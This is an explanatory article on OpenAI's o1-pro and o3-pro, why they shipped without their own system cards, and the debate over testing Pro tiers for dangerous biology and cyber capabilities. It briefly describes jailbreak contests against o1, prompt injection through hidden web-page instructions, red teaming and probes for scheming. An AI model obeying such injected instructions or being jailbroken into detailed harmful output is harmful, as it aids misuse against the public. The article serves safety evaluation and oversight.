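# Safety documentation for OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-pro

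## What o1-pro, o3-pro and system cards are

o1-pro and o3-pro are versions of two reasoning models, o1 and o3, from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Each spends more computation on an answer than the ordinary version of the same model, and each costs more. Such a version is a heavy-compute tier, or Pro tier for short, and the ordinary model on which it runs is its base model.

In a system card, a developer reports at release how it tested a model for safety, what risk ratings it gave and what safeguards it added. OpenAI published system cards for o1 and o3, but none for o1-pro or o3-pro. Its stated reason for o3-pro was that o3-pro runs on the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card covers it. Critics answer that the extra computation Pro versions use can make a model more capable, and that OpenAI should test the version it sells for dangerous skills.

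### Reasoning models and inference compute

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional chatbot starts its reply with the first token it generates, while a reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again before replying. OpenAI trains its models to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results over many attempts. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the models learn through this training to refine their reasoning and try different strategies. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* calls the tokens in the chain of thought "reasoning tokens", as distinct from the tokens of the prompt and the visible answer.

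OpenAI released its first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The full o1 followed in December 2024 and o3 on April 16, 2025.

Inference compute, also known as test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A developer can raise or lower it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists changes to the API, the service programmers use to send requests to the models. Its December 17, 2024 entry covers a new setting that let programmers choose how much reasoning effort o1 should make. OpenAI itself also adjusts inference compute on models already in use. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later reasoning model, because users preferred faster responses. It also cut the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on February 4, and the model's name stayed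 the same throughout.

### Release dates and prices

OpenAI first offered the heavier version of o1 in ChatGPT, as part of a new subscription. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported the launch on December 5, 2024, at $200 a month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, subscribers got unlimited use of o1 and some other models, and a new option named "o1 pro mode". Answers in that mode took long enough that OpenAI added a progress bar and a notification for users who had switched to another conversation.

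Programmers had to wait until March 19, 2025, when OpenAI released o1-pro in the API. The model page, OpenAI's *o1-pro*, lists prices of $150 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $600 per million output tokens (the text the model generates). TechRepublic's *Have Some Spare Cash?* compares these prices with the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1, so o1-pro costs ten times as much.

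o3-pro arrived in ChatGPT and the API on the same day, June 10, 2025. In ChatGPT it took the place of o1-pro for subscribers to the Pro and Team plans, and OpenAI promised it to Enterprise and Edu customers a week later. Unlike o1-pro, it could use ChatGPT's tools, among them web search, file analysis and the programming language Python. OpenAI's *o3-pro* page gives its API price as $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

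| Pro tier | Release | Price | Price of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode | ChatGPT, December 5, 2024 | $200 a month, within ChatGPT Pro | Unlimited o1 within the same plan |
| o1-pro | API, March 19, 2025 | $150 input, $600 output per million tokens | $15 input, $60 output |
| o3-pro | API and ChatGPT, June 10, 2025 | $20 input, $80 output per million tokens | $2 input, $8 output |

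o3-pro has cost ten times as much as o3 only since the day it launched. In *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, a post for OpenAI on its developer forum, edwinarbus (2025) announced that o3 now cost 80% less because the company had made the software that serves it more efficient, and that the model had not changed. A day earlier, o3 had cost $10 and $40, half the price of o3-pro, so the price ratio is a poor guide to the compute ratio.

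OpenAI has since scheduled all four models for retirement from the API. *Deprecation notice* (2026), another post on the developer forum, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o1 and o1-pro. OpenAI set a shutdown date of December 11, 2026 for o3 and o3-pro.

### How the Pro tiers spend the extra compute

OpenAI has disclosed little about how o1-pro and o3-pro use their additional compute. On the two model pages, it writes in almost the same words that the model "uses more compute to think harder" and gives consistently better answers. In the launch announcements, it adds that the Pro tiers think longer. There are two main possibilities for what the models do with the extra compute.

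One is longer reasoning. The model continues a single chain of thought for more tokens before it answers, which gives it more room to check a calculation or abandon a bad idea.

The other is parallel reasoning. The system runs several independent chains of thought on the same question at once, then turns the results into one answer. It can take a majority vote, have a model grade the candidates and pick one, or have a model read them all and write a new reply. The user waits about as long as the slowest chain takes, plus the time for the final step, but the provider pays for every chain. A product can use both methods.

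A more technical description seems to have first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, 2025. GPT-5 succeeded o3, and the card labels its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. The card states that ChatGPT also offered gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", and labels this setting gpt-5-thinking-pro. A table pairing each GPT-5 model with an earlier one lists o3 Pro as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-pro.

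It is reasonable to infer from this that o3-pro, and probably o1-pro, also used parallel reasoning. This is not certain, because OpenAI offered the table as a helpful way to think of the new models, and a new model can work differently from the one it replaces.

OpenAI's emphasis on reliability also suggests parallel reasoning, but doesn't prove it. When OpenAI launched o1 pro mode, it named reliability as the main strength and measured it with a stricter test than usual, in which the model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. OpenAI used the same "4/4 reliability" test for o3-pro. Running several chains of thought in parallel and taking a vote is good at improving this kind of score. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80% of its runs. It will pass the test about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth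 power). If the product instead runs five independent chains for each answer and returns whatever at least three of them agree on, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 94%, and the chance of passing the test to about 79%. A longer single chain of thought could also raise a model from 80% to 94%, so the emphasis on reliability fits either explanation.

The later history of the Pro tier gives a stronger hint about how it works. In the API, o1-pro and o3-pro each had its own model name and dated version. With GPT-5.6, released on July 9, 2026, OpenAI made Pro a mode that a programmer switches on for an ordinary model. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on the developer forum, Pro mode is independent of the reasoning effort setting and uses more tokens at the same price per token. If effort controls how long the model reasons, Pro must add something else, and parallel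 chains of reasoning are the obvious candidate. To replace o3-pro, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from September 2026, with Pro mode switched on. This shows how OpenAI sees the product in 2026, though, and the company could have changed how Pro works since o3-pro came out.

Waiting time is little help. OpenAI warned that some o3-pro requests may take several minutes, but attributed part of the delay to the tools. Developers on the forum also complained of long waits for trivial o3-pro requests at launch, and one suspected a queue.

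### What a system card reports

The o1 card is typical. It describes the data and methods behind the model, then reports the results of OpenAI's safety tests. Many of these tests check whether the model does what OpenAI wants when a user asks for something harmful or tries to trick it. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship without a chain of thought. OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and counted how often the model made up facts. External testers also attacked the model, an exercise known as red teaming.

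Dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, measure skills that could contribute to severe harm, mainly in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, so a high score is worrying. The distinction matters for the Pro tiers because a model that reasons for longer may follow its safety rules more closely but also be better at solving hard virology problems.

### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm and choosing the safeguards they need. OpenAI changed the framework between the two base models, o1 and o3.

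When o1 came out, OpenAI graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards ("post-mitigation") was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below.

The o3 card was the first under version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI adopted in April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists three tracked areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Version 2 has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical, and a model that reaches either must have specified safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

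Testers first run the dangerous-capability tests on some version of the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and determines whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, OpenAI must put the matching safeguards in place. The group found that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini reached High in any of the three areas, so the launch did not trigger the safeguards for that level.

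A High rating no longer rules out a release. Four months later, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking with the safeguards for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the biological threshold but treated it as High as a precaution.

The assessment of o3-pro therefore depends heavily on the finding for o3. If the extra compute does not push o3-pro over a capability threshold, the finding holds for both models and a second round of tests would not have changed the release. If it does, OpenAI sold o3-pro without safeguards that its own policy requires at that level of capability.

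### Elicitation and scaffolds

Whether a model reaches a threshold depends partly on how hard testers try to draw out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, suitable tools, more time to reason and more attempts. If elicitation is weak, a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to prompt the model.

Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, repeats its attempts or selects among its answers. Scaffolds can affect scores enough that developers mention them when reporting results. When OpenAI announced o3's record score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, it said it had not built a custom scaffold for the model.

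If the Pro tiers do use parallel reasoning, the distinction between model and scaffold becomes less clear. A tester who runs o3 many times on one task and uses a program to choose among the answers would have built something close to o3-pro. The similarity depends on the number of chains and the method for choosing among them. OpenAI has described neither for o1-pro or o3-pro.

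## OpenAI's case that the same model needs no second card

### The o3-pro statement

In its release note of June 10, 2025, OpenAI wrote that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that therefore "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card". This sentence is the note's only passage on safety. OpenAI did not say whether it had run any safety tests on o3-pro, or explain why sharing an underlying model makes a separate system card unnecessary.

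In that sentence, OpenAI assumes that safety results belong to the underlying model, not the product. But it treated performance differently, and the same note reports separate math, science and code scores for o3-pro, which were higher than o3's.

### What OpenAI published about o1-pro

OpenAI only implied that o1-pro needed no second system card. In the December 2024 launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned neither safety tests nor a system card. Its *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the launch.

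OpenAI wrote that the o1 card's evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models". The card came out on the same day as o1 pro mode, so OpenAI may have counted the mode as part of this family.

The rest of the card counts against OpenAI's case. In the introduction, OpenAI describes the safety work as covering o1 and o1-mini. The only other member of the series it names is o1-preview, and the card never mentions "o1 pro mode". In the sentence about the family, OpenAI also warns that scores may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Those are small differences between the tested model and the released one, whereas a Pro tier deliberately uses more compute.

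The best evidence that OpenAI sees both Pro tiers the same way came six months later, when it opened the o3-pro note with "Like o1-pro". OpenAI would probably defend the missing o1-pro card as it did the missing o3-pro card, but this is an inference.

### The argument from unchanged weights

OpenAI's sentence is short, but there is a fuller argument that would support it:

1. The Pro tier has the same weights as its base model, and so the same safety training. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its output.)
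2. OpenAI's safeguards outside the model, such as output filters and account suspensions, apply to both versions.
3. A user with access only to the base model can approximate the Pro tier by asking the same question many times and picking the best answer.
4. So if the base model stays below a danger threshold when testers push it hard, the Pro tier does too.

The points about weights and safeguards draw on OpenAI's own documents. The other two come from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of discussion of AI safety, who was trying to reconstruct OpenAI's view. OpenAI has not made either point in its statements on o1-pro or o3-pro.

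"The same underlying model" most naturally means that o3-pro has the same weights as o3. A model learns in training which requests to refuse, so o3-pro should refuse roughly what o3 refuses. More reasoning might even help, since OpenAI says chain of thought makes the o1 models better at following safety rules.

However, a Pro tier may also use a second model to pick among its answers. When deep research, an o3-based web search product, used a second model to summarize its chain of thought, OpenAI ran safety tests on the summarizer as well.

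Even if a Pro tier refuses as often as its base model, it could still do more harm. For the o1 card, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests. Contestants succeeded in 6% of their attempts to get harmful text from o1, against about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer, more detailed answers once a user got past its refusals. This compares two separate models, not a Pro tier with its base model, but a Pro tier could plausibly have the same problem.

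In the o1 card, OpenAI lists safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that block or warn about unsafe use, monitoring, and the suspension of users who break the rules. These act on text and accounts, so they should work the same whichever version of the model produced an answer. They can also catch problems that pre-release tests missed. On June 6, 2025, four days before the o3-pro launch, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini that was less than a week old because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

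But the safeguards o3-pro shared with o3 were only those OpenAI considered sufficient for a model rated below High. The argument from shared safeguards therefore assumes that o3's rating also applies to o3-pro, and can't be used to show that it does.

The commenter was replying to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), a post complaining that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card or, as far as the authors knew, any safety tests. The commenter's impression was that Pro models have the same weights as the ordinary versions, plus a scaffold that generates several chains of thought and selects the best. The commenter argued that if OpenAI's tests show the ordinary model is safe even in a malicious user's scaffold, it must also be safe in OpenAI's. The authors then added a note accepting that Pro models are "probably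 just fancy scaffolding", but kept their recommendations.

Outsiders can't copy the Pro scaffold exactly because OpenAI doesn't reveal the full chain of thought in the API. As a workaround, the commenter suggested asking the ordinary model to summarize its reasoning in each answer, then having a model compare the answers and choose one.

At launch prices, ten o3 answers cost the same as one o3-pro answer of the same length, not counting the cost of comparing them to pick the best. Anyone with an API account and some programming skill could have built a rough imitation of o3-pro this way on the day it came out. If that imitation was good, withholding o3-pro would have done little to keep its abilities from a determined user.

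Its quality would depend on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it scored o1. On coding problems from its own job interviews, OpenAI gave credit if any of 128 attempts succeeded, because each problem came with tests that could check every attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, it averaged the attempts, since an engineer fixing a bug wouldn't have the correct tests in advance.

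The commenter's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a test computer. It's weaker for biology, where a novice with ten different lab protocols may not be able to tell which one works. If OpenAI's selection method is better than the novice's, o3-pro gives the novice help that asking o3 repeatedly does not.

### What the argument assumes about the base tests

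OpenAI's argument depends entirely on the premise that its tests of the base model already captured everything the Pro tier can do. If the base model is below the danger threshold with every possible scaffold, it is also below the threshold with the scaffold OpenAI uses for the Pro tier, so the Pro tier needs no tests of its own.

Testers can only try a few scaffolds, though. They can draw a conclusion about p only if one of those scaffolds was at least as powerful as p, or if every score was so far below T that p couldn't make up the difference.

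OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that its dangerous-capability tests "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", and that longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more than the tests had. It also expected that techniques using more inference compute could raise o1's score on SWE-bench Verified. The o1 results therefore don't set an upper limit on what o1-pro can do.

The margin below the threshold gives OpenAI a better argument, at least for o1 and biology. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not enable non-experts to create biological threats because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. More reasoning doesn't give anyone those skills, so the conclusion would probably have held for o1-pro too.

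The margin is less certain for o3-pro, since OpenAI treated o3's successor as High in biology only two months later. OpenAI also then described its results for the ordinary model as "strong proxies" for the Pro setting. In the o3-pro note, OpenAI made no such claim about how close the two versions' test results are.

### Deep research and o3 Operator

OpenAI published separate safety documents for two other products built on o3, and their differences from o3-pro show roughly when it considered a new document necessary.

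Deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, runs on an early version of o3. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* in February 2025. OpenAI had trained the model on new browsing tasks and added safety data for the risks of browsing. Those risks included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page for the model to follow, and loss of privacy, because the model could assemble scattered facts about a person into a profile.

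OpenAI also ran dangerous-capability tests on deep research itself. It tested one version with the final safety training and one without, ran tests with and without browsing, and adapted its scaffolds to the type of task. It then did further testing before offering the product to more users.

Deep research is an imperfect comparison, however, because OpenAI had no o3 card to refer to in February and did not publish one until April.

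The other product, o3 Operator, is a closer match. Operator is an agent that uses its own web browser to carry out tasks for a user, and OpenAI originally built it on GPT-4o. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced that model with a version of o3 and published a five-page *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (OpenAI, 2025). It had trained this version further with additional safety data on using a computer.

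The o3 Operator addendum contains new results for refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Where OpenAI compared the two models, most results were close to o3's, but on one category of personal data requests, o3 Operator avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, against 100% for o3. Since a small amount of new training can change how a model behaves, there is good reason to test again after fine-tuning. That reason does not apply to o3-pro if its weights are the same as o3's.

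For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI made almost the same argument for o3 Operator as for o3-pro. It wrote that o3 Operator "inherits" o3's ratings below High in all three tracked areas, because it was a variant of o3 with little additional training and had no direct access to a coding environment. But OpenAI also ran its biology tests on o3 Operator, found that the model scored lower than o3, and concluded that it remained below High.

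Eighteen days later, OpenAI released o3-pro with no published check of this kind. o3-pro was more likely than o3 Operator to exceed o3's results. OpenAI advertised it as better than o3 in math, science and code, while o3 Operator had fewer tools than o3 and was weaker in biology. That made o3-pro the more important of the two to test for crossing a capability threshold.

OpenAI's position makes more sense if the aim is to catch new kinds of behavior. New training can weaken refusals, and a browser exposes a model to hostile web pages. o3-pro had the same training as o3, if OpenAI's statement is right, and largely the same tools. The extra compute could change how well the model did tasks that o3 could already attempt. OpenAI never stated this rule for deciding which products get their own document, but it fits all three cases.

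### Staff time and frequent launches

Another argument, which OpenAI did not make in the o3-pro note, is that safety tests take time and the company was releasing models quickly. In the roughly four months before o3-pro, it launched o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, o1-pro in the API, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and o3 Operator, as well as several updates to GPT-4o.

A full set of tests is a lot of work. For the o1 card, OpenAI collected thousands of comparisons from 46 biology experts and had six other experts answer questions with o1's help over a week. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological risks talked to the model, and red teamers worked on it from October to early December. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 15 days on early versions of o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's card for those models. Staff who repeated all this for o3-pro would have had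 less time for the next new model, where there was more to learn.

This is a good reason not to write a second full card, but a weaker reason to publish no new safety results, because some of the tests are cheap. Two of the biology tests in the o1 card, on virology problems and faulty lab protocols, have 458 questions in total. If o3-pro generated 10,000 tokens per answer, running both tests once would cost less than $400 at the public price. OpenAI would also have needed to grade the answers, but it already had the questions and human experts' scores for comparison.

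OpenAI also didn't need a full card to publish the results. It could have written a short addendum, as it did for o3 Operator, or used its newly opened Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where it posted detailed safety results for GPT-4.1 in May 2025.

OpenAI had already saved time by reusing test results from a closely related model. The *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, reports tests on two checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), one nearly final and the other released. The released checkpoint had some additional training, but OpenAI judged that the earlier one's results from red teaming and from two persuasion tests with human participants still applied. It ran all the other evaluations on the released checkpoint. OpenAI could have done the same with o3-pro, relying on o3's results for the tests that need people and running the automated ones on o3-pro itself.

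## The critics' case that the paid product should be tested

The main critics of the missing cards agree that OpenAI should assess the product a customer can buy, even if that product has the same weights as a model OpenAI has already tested. They would have accepted less than a second full system card, such as a few results for the Pro tier, or even a sentence from OpenAI saying that it had decided not to run the tests.

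### Brundage and Mowshowitz on o3-pro

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, made this argument in a thread soon after the o3-pro launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduced the thread with his own comments in *o3 turns pro* (June 2025).

Brundage argued that developers use the term "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". The older term, "model card", refers to a document about a trained model. On his reading, a system card should also cover what surrounds the model, which for o3-pro would include whatever software turns the extra compute into better answers.

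OpenAI's cards give this argument some support, because the o1 card also covers safeguards outside the model. If the card should cover software that makes the product safer, it's hard to see why it should leave out software that makes the product more capable. Still, the name of a document can't show that o3-pro needed new tests, only that "the same underlying model" is an incomplete answer.

Brundage allowed that OpenAI might have skipped a full assessment under its Preparedness Framework because the results would have been similar and its staff were busy with other launches. If so, he thought, "they should just say that". He suspected that o3-pro was at the same level as o3 under the framework, and wrote that he wouldn't be very concerned if models were never going to get more capable than this. But he worried about habit, because more launches were coming and he thought lax processes,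 corner-cutting and groupthink were becoming more dangerous each day.

This argument doesn't require o3-pro to be dangerous, so evidence that it was harmless would not refute it. It does depend on a prediction that OpenAI would keep releasing Pro models without system cards as its models improved. That prediction was partly right. OpenAI discussed the Pro setting in the GPT-5 system card two months after releasing o3-pro, but later released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without cards.

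Mowshowitz was more interested in the results. He doubted that the o3 card could already contain everything worth reporting about "likely the most powerful model out there". Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, also ranks o3-pro first among the 121 models it was tracking when o3-pro came out. But on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, o3-pro and o3 both have a rounded score of 147, just ahead of a Google DeepMind model at 145. By this measure, o3-pro, which had no card of its own, was barely stronger than o3, which did. The index measures general ability, so the gap could have been larger in virology or hacking.

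A reader looking for safety information on o3-pro had to follow a chain of links. In a June 10 update to its April announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) described o3-pro as a version of o3 "designed to think longer" and referred readers to the release notes. There, OpenAI referred them to the o3 card, which it did not appear to have updated. Mowshowitz called the release notes "not quite nothing" and pointed out that they contain no assessment under the Preparedness Framework.

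Mowshowitz agreed with Brundage that OpenAI could do without a system card if it stated its case. He suggested OpenAI could have said that it had tested o3 at higher inference costs, as he thought it should have, and so had in effect been testing o3-pro all along. This would have been the best answer, because it would supply the premise that OpenAI's argument needs. OpenAI did not make this claim in its statement on o3-pro.

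OpenAI could also have said that its staff had tested o3-pro and found no meaningful difference from o3 in the capabilities that matter for safety. Mowshowitz guessed that this was roughly what had happened, and said it would be fine if it were true and OpenAI said so publicly.

The last defense he considered was that o3-pro didn't count as a release because only $200-a-month subscribers could use it. He rejected the principle, though he thought it would be consistent with OpenAI's earlier decisions. The premise was also false, since OpenAI put o3-pro in the API on the same day.

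Mowshowitz wanted test scores even if OpenAI gave a good explanation. The o3 card has charts of results from dangerous-capability tests, and he presumed that o3-pro would score differently. "I want o3-pro on those charts," he wrote. A statement of the kind Brundage asked for would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, but outsiders would have had to take it on trust. Published scores would have let them judge how close o3-pro was to the High threshold. Scores identical to o3's would also have been useful, as evidence for OpenAI's position.

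### Testing only the Pro tier

Mowshowitz went further in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had focused the system card on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, the model for quick answers, and put evaluations of the other models in an appendix. Mowshowitz asked whether the card should have focused on gpt-5-thinking-pro instead. He argued that OpenAI should at least use only the Pro version for any Preparedness Framework test without time pressure.

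Mowshowitz thought the reason for testing the Pro tier was obvious and did not explain it, but it can be reconstructed. Someone who spends months planning an attack can wait 20 minutes for an answer, so the most capable version on sale determines how much help that person can get. If the Pro tier is below a danger threshold, the ordinary version almost certainly is too, but a low score for the ordinary version doesn't give the same assurance about the Pro tier. OpenAI was using the ordinary model as a proxy for the Pro tier, and Mowshowitz wanted it to test the Pro tier and use that as a proxy for the ordinary model.

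The proposal's weak point is that a Pro tier is not always the stronger version. Bindu Reddy, whose team ran o3-pro on the public benchmark LiveBench, reported that its overall score was no better than o3's. On agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work through a programming task in many steps, it scored far below o3, a result Reddy blamed on poor tool use.

Cybersecurity and AI research tests often require the same skill, so a tester who used only o3-pro might have underestimated the danger from o3. It would be safer to judge a family of products by whichever version scores highest on each test. OpenAI would have to run at least some of the tests on both models to find out which version that is.

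### o1 pro mode and the replies from OpenAI

The complaint is older than o3-pro. In December 2024, the month o1 pro mode came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's data reflected neither the o1 it had released nor o1 pro. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to which version, and two days later he had not received a substantive answer.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote publicly that some of the results in the o1 card came from an earlier checkpoint and that the released o1 was better. When asked why OpenAI had not updated the card, Roon said that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

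None of this was about o1 pro, and Roon was not speaking formally for the company. But the remark about certification fairly describes the purpose of dangerous-capability tests. By that standard, the tests in the o1 card certified o1 pro mode only if o1 was far enough below the danger thresholds that the extra compute would not push it over them.

Mowshowitz recorded no reply from OpenAI to Brundage's comments on o3-pro.

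### The March 2026 post on GPT-5.4 Pro

Parv Mahajan and a co-author raised the issue again in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. While testing another model, they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Pro did noticeably better. They looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with theirs and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. Their best guess was that for at least two months it had been the strongest model in the world on dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

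When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, it again published a system card that covered only the Thinking version. Critics wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro was likely the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, running cyberattacks and operating a computer.

The claim about GPT-5.4 Pro's strength came from general benchmarks. The authors compared the scores OpenAI had published for it with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

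| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro had a clear lead on two of the four benchmarks, was level with Gemini on science questions and was slightly behind it on Humanity's Last Exam. None of these is a dangerous-capability test. The critics expected GPT-5.4 Pro to lead on virology and biology tests as well, because those also reward broad knowledge and reasoning, and scores on them rise with inference compute. This is a reasonable guess. They also admitted that agentic coding was the biggest gap in their case.

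Mahajan and the co-author thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, where its classifiers can block requests about weapons. This reasoning applies less well to o3-pro, which OpenAI released without the safeguards for a High biology rating.

The critics' concern was the loss of information. They thought the release set a bad precedent and gave researchers a false picture of the risks from leading models. If tests had shown GPT-5.4 Pro to be much better at dual-use tasks, the critics would have revised their forecasts of when AI would become seriously dangerous. This is a good argument for publishing results, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have held back the product.

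### The correction and the scaffolding reply

A reader of the post then quoted OpenAI's June 2025 sentence about o3-pro and the o3 card. One author replied that they had been "totally unaware" of it, and also found the earlier comments by Brundage and Mowshowitz. In a correction to the post, the authors wrote that Pro versions had lacked safety cards since at least o3-pro and that others had noticed. They also crossed out their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the issue. o1 pro mode, which came before o3-pro, had no card of its own either.

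In the comments, the same author suggested replacing "SOTA model" with "SOTA system". This is Brundage's distinction, and it makes the claim easier to defend. If GPT-5.4 Pro is GPT-5.4 Thinking in a scaffold, then OpenAI did test the model, but the best system on sale could still have had no published safety tests.

The authors stood by their recommendations for three reasons:

- The best system is meaningfully more capable than the model alone in areas relevant to catastrophic risk. They argued that OpenAI must think so too, because it charges much more for the Pro version, lists it separately in the API and presents it as the stronger product.
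- OpenAI has made statements about when it will release benchmark scores for Pro models, and outsiders have difficulty checking them.
- Many other developers publish too little testing for anyone to assess the risks of their models.

The first reason is the important one for Pro tiers, but the evidence for it is weak. A high price shows that the product uses a lot of compute and that some customers find the answers worth paying for, but not that it is better at designing a virus. The last reason has nothing to do with Pro tiers, though it's a good reason for more outside testing.

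The strongest reply to the critics came from the LessWrong commenter who prompted the correction, and who argued that tests of the base model should already cover any scaffold. Another commenter answered that testers should measure the whole system, and that what "a badly run model can do" hardly matters. Both positions imply that testers should measure the model at its best. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI's tests of the base model had done so.

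The authors had one piece of evidence that OpenAI didn't always think its tests of the ordinary model fully covered the Pro setting. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that parallel compute can improve results on some evaluations, and it ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold. The authors conceded that they couldn't tell whether OpenAI should have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, or whether it had done so privately.

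The reader suggested building a homemade scaffold around GPT-5.4 Thinking and comparing its results on dangerous-capability tests with those of the model alone. A large gap would mean that results for the ordinary model are a poor guide to the Pro tier. A small gap would help OpenAI's case, although the company's own scaffold might be better.

### Untested, unpublished or unexplained

The critics' complaints combine three different claims. One is that OpenAI did not test a Pro tier, another is that it tested the tier but kept the results private, and another is that it gave no reason for skipping the tests. OpenAI's statements about the four Pro tiers that drew most of the criticism are as follows:

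| Pro tier | What OpenAI disclosed about safety tests on it | Reason OpenAI gave for relying on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | Nothing | None |
| o3-pro | Nothing | It uses the same underlying model as o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | It ran the biology tests but did not rerun the others | Results for gpt-5-thinking are "strong proxies" |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Nothing that Mahajan and the co-author could find | None that they could find |

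We know that OpenAI did not test a tier only in the case of gpt-5-thinking-pro, and only for tests outside biology, because OpenAI said so. For the other three tiers, OpenAI published no results, so it may have run no tests or run them privately. Mahajan and the co-author wrote that they would bet "significant money" that OpenAI had not tested GPT-5.4 Pro as thoroughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could be true even if OpenAI had run several tests on Pro. Brundage did not settle whether OpenAI had tested o3-pro.

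OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 makes it somewhat more likely that it had not tested o3-pro either. In both cases it cited the results for the ordinary model, and in the GPT-5 card it explained that this was why it had not repeated most of the tests. But OpenAI had run biology tests on o3 Operator only weeks before it released o3-pro, so it was willing to test a variant of o3 when it saw a reason to.

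There is no direct evidence that OpenAI tested a Pro tier and withheld the results. Mowshowitz's guess that OpenAI had tested o3-pro comes closest, but he meant it charitably and inferred it because OpenAI seemed unconcerned.

The evidence best supports the complaint about missing explanations. The complaint is entirely true of o1-pro. For o3-pro, OpenAI explained why it was not publishing a separate card but did not say whether it had assessed the product, which is what Brundage wanted to know. For GPT-5, it said which tests it had not repeated and why, which is the sort of statement he had asked for. That answers the complaint even for someone who thinks OpenAI should have repeated the tests.

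### A small outside team

Mahajan and the co-author did not want to wait for OpenAI to change its policy. They had assumed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would publish something like a model card with every leading model, but concluded that they could no longer count on it. They proposed that an existing organization assign one to three people to test each major model on release if its developer had not published a substantial system card. The team would run a ready-made set of tests and publish a report on the model's potential for catastrophic misuse and any signs of scheming or other bad behavior.

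They suggested starting with two biology benchmarks (ABC-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test); EVM-Bench, which covers security flaws in blockchain programs; and Petri, a tool that automatically probes a model for worrying behavior. They also wanted safety researchers at the companies to agree on common benchmarks and to share the questions with vetted outsiders when publishing them would be risky. This would let outsiders compare models from different companies, which is difficult when each developer reports its own tests.

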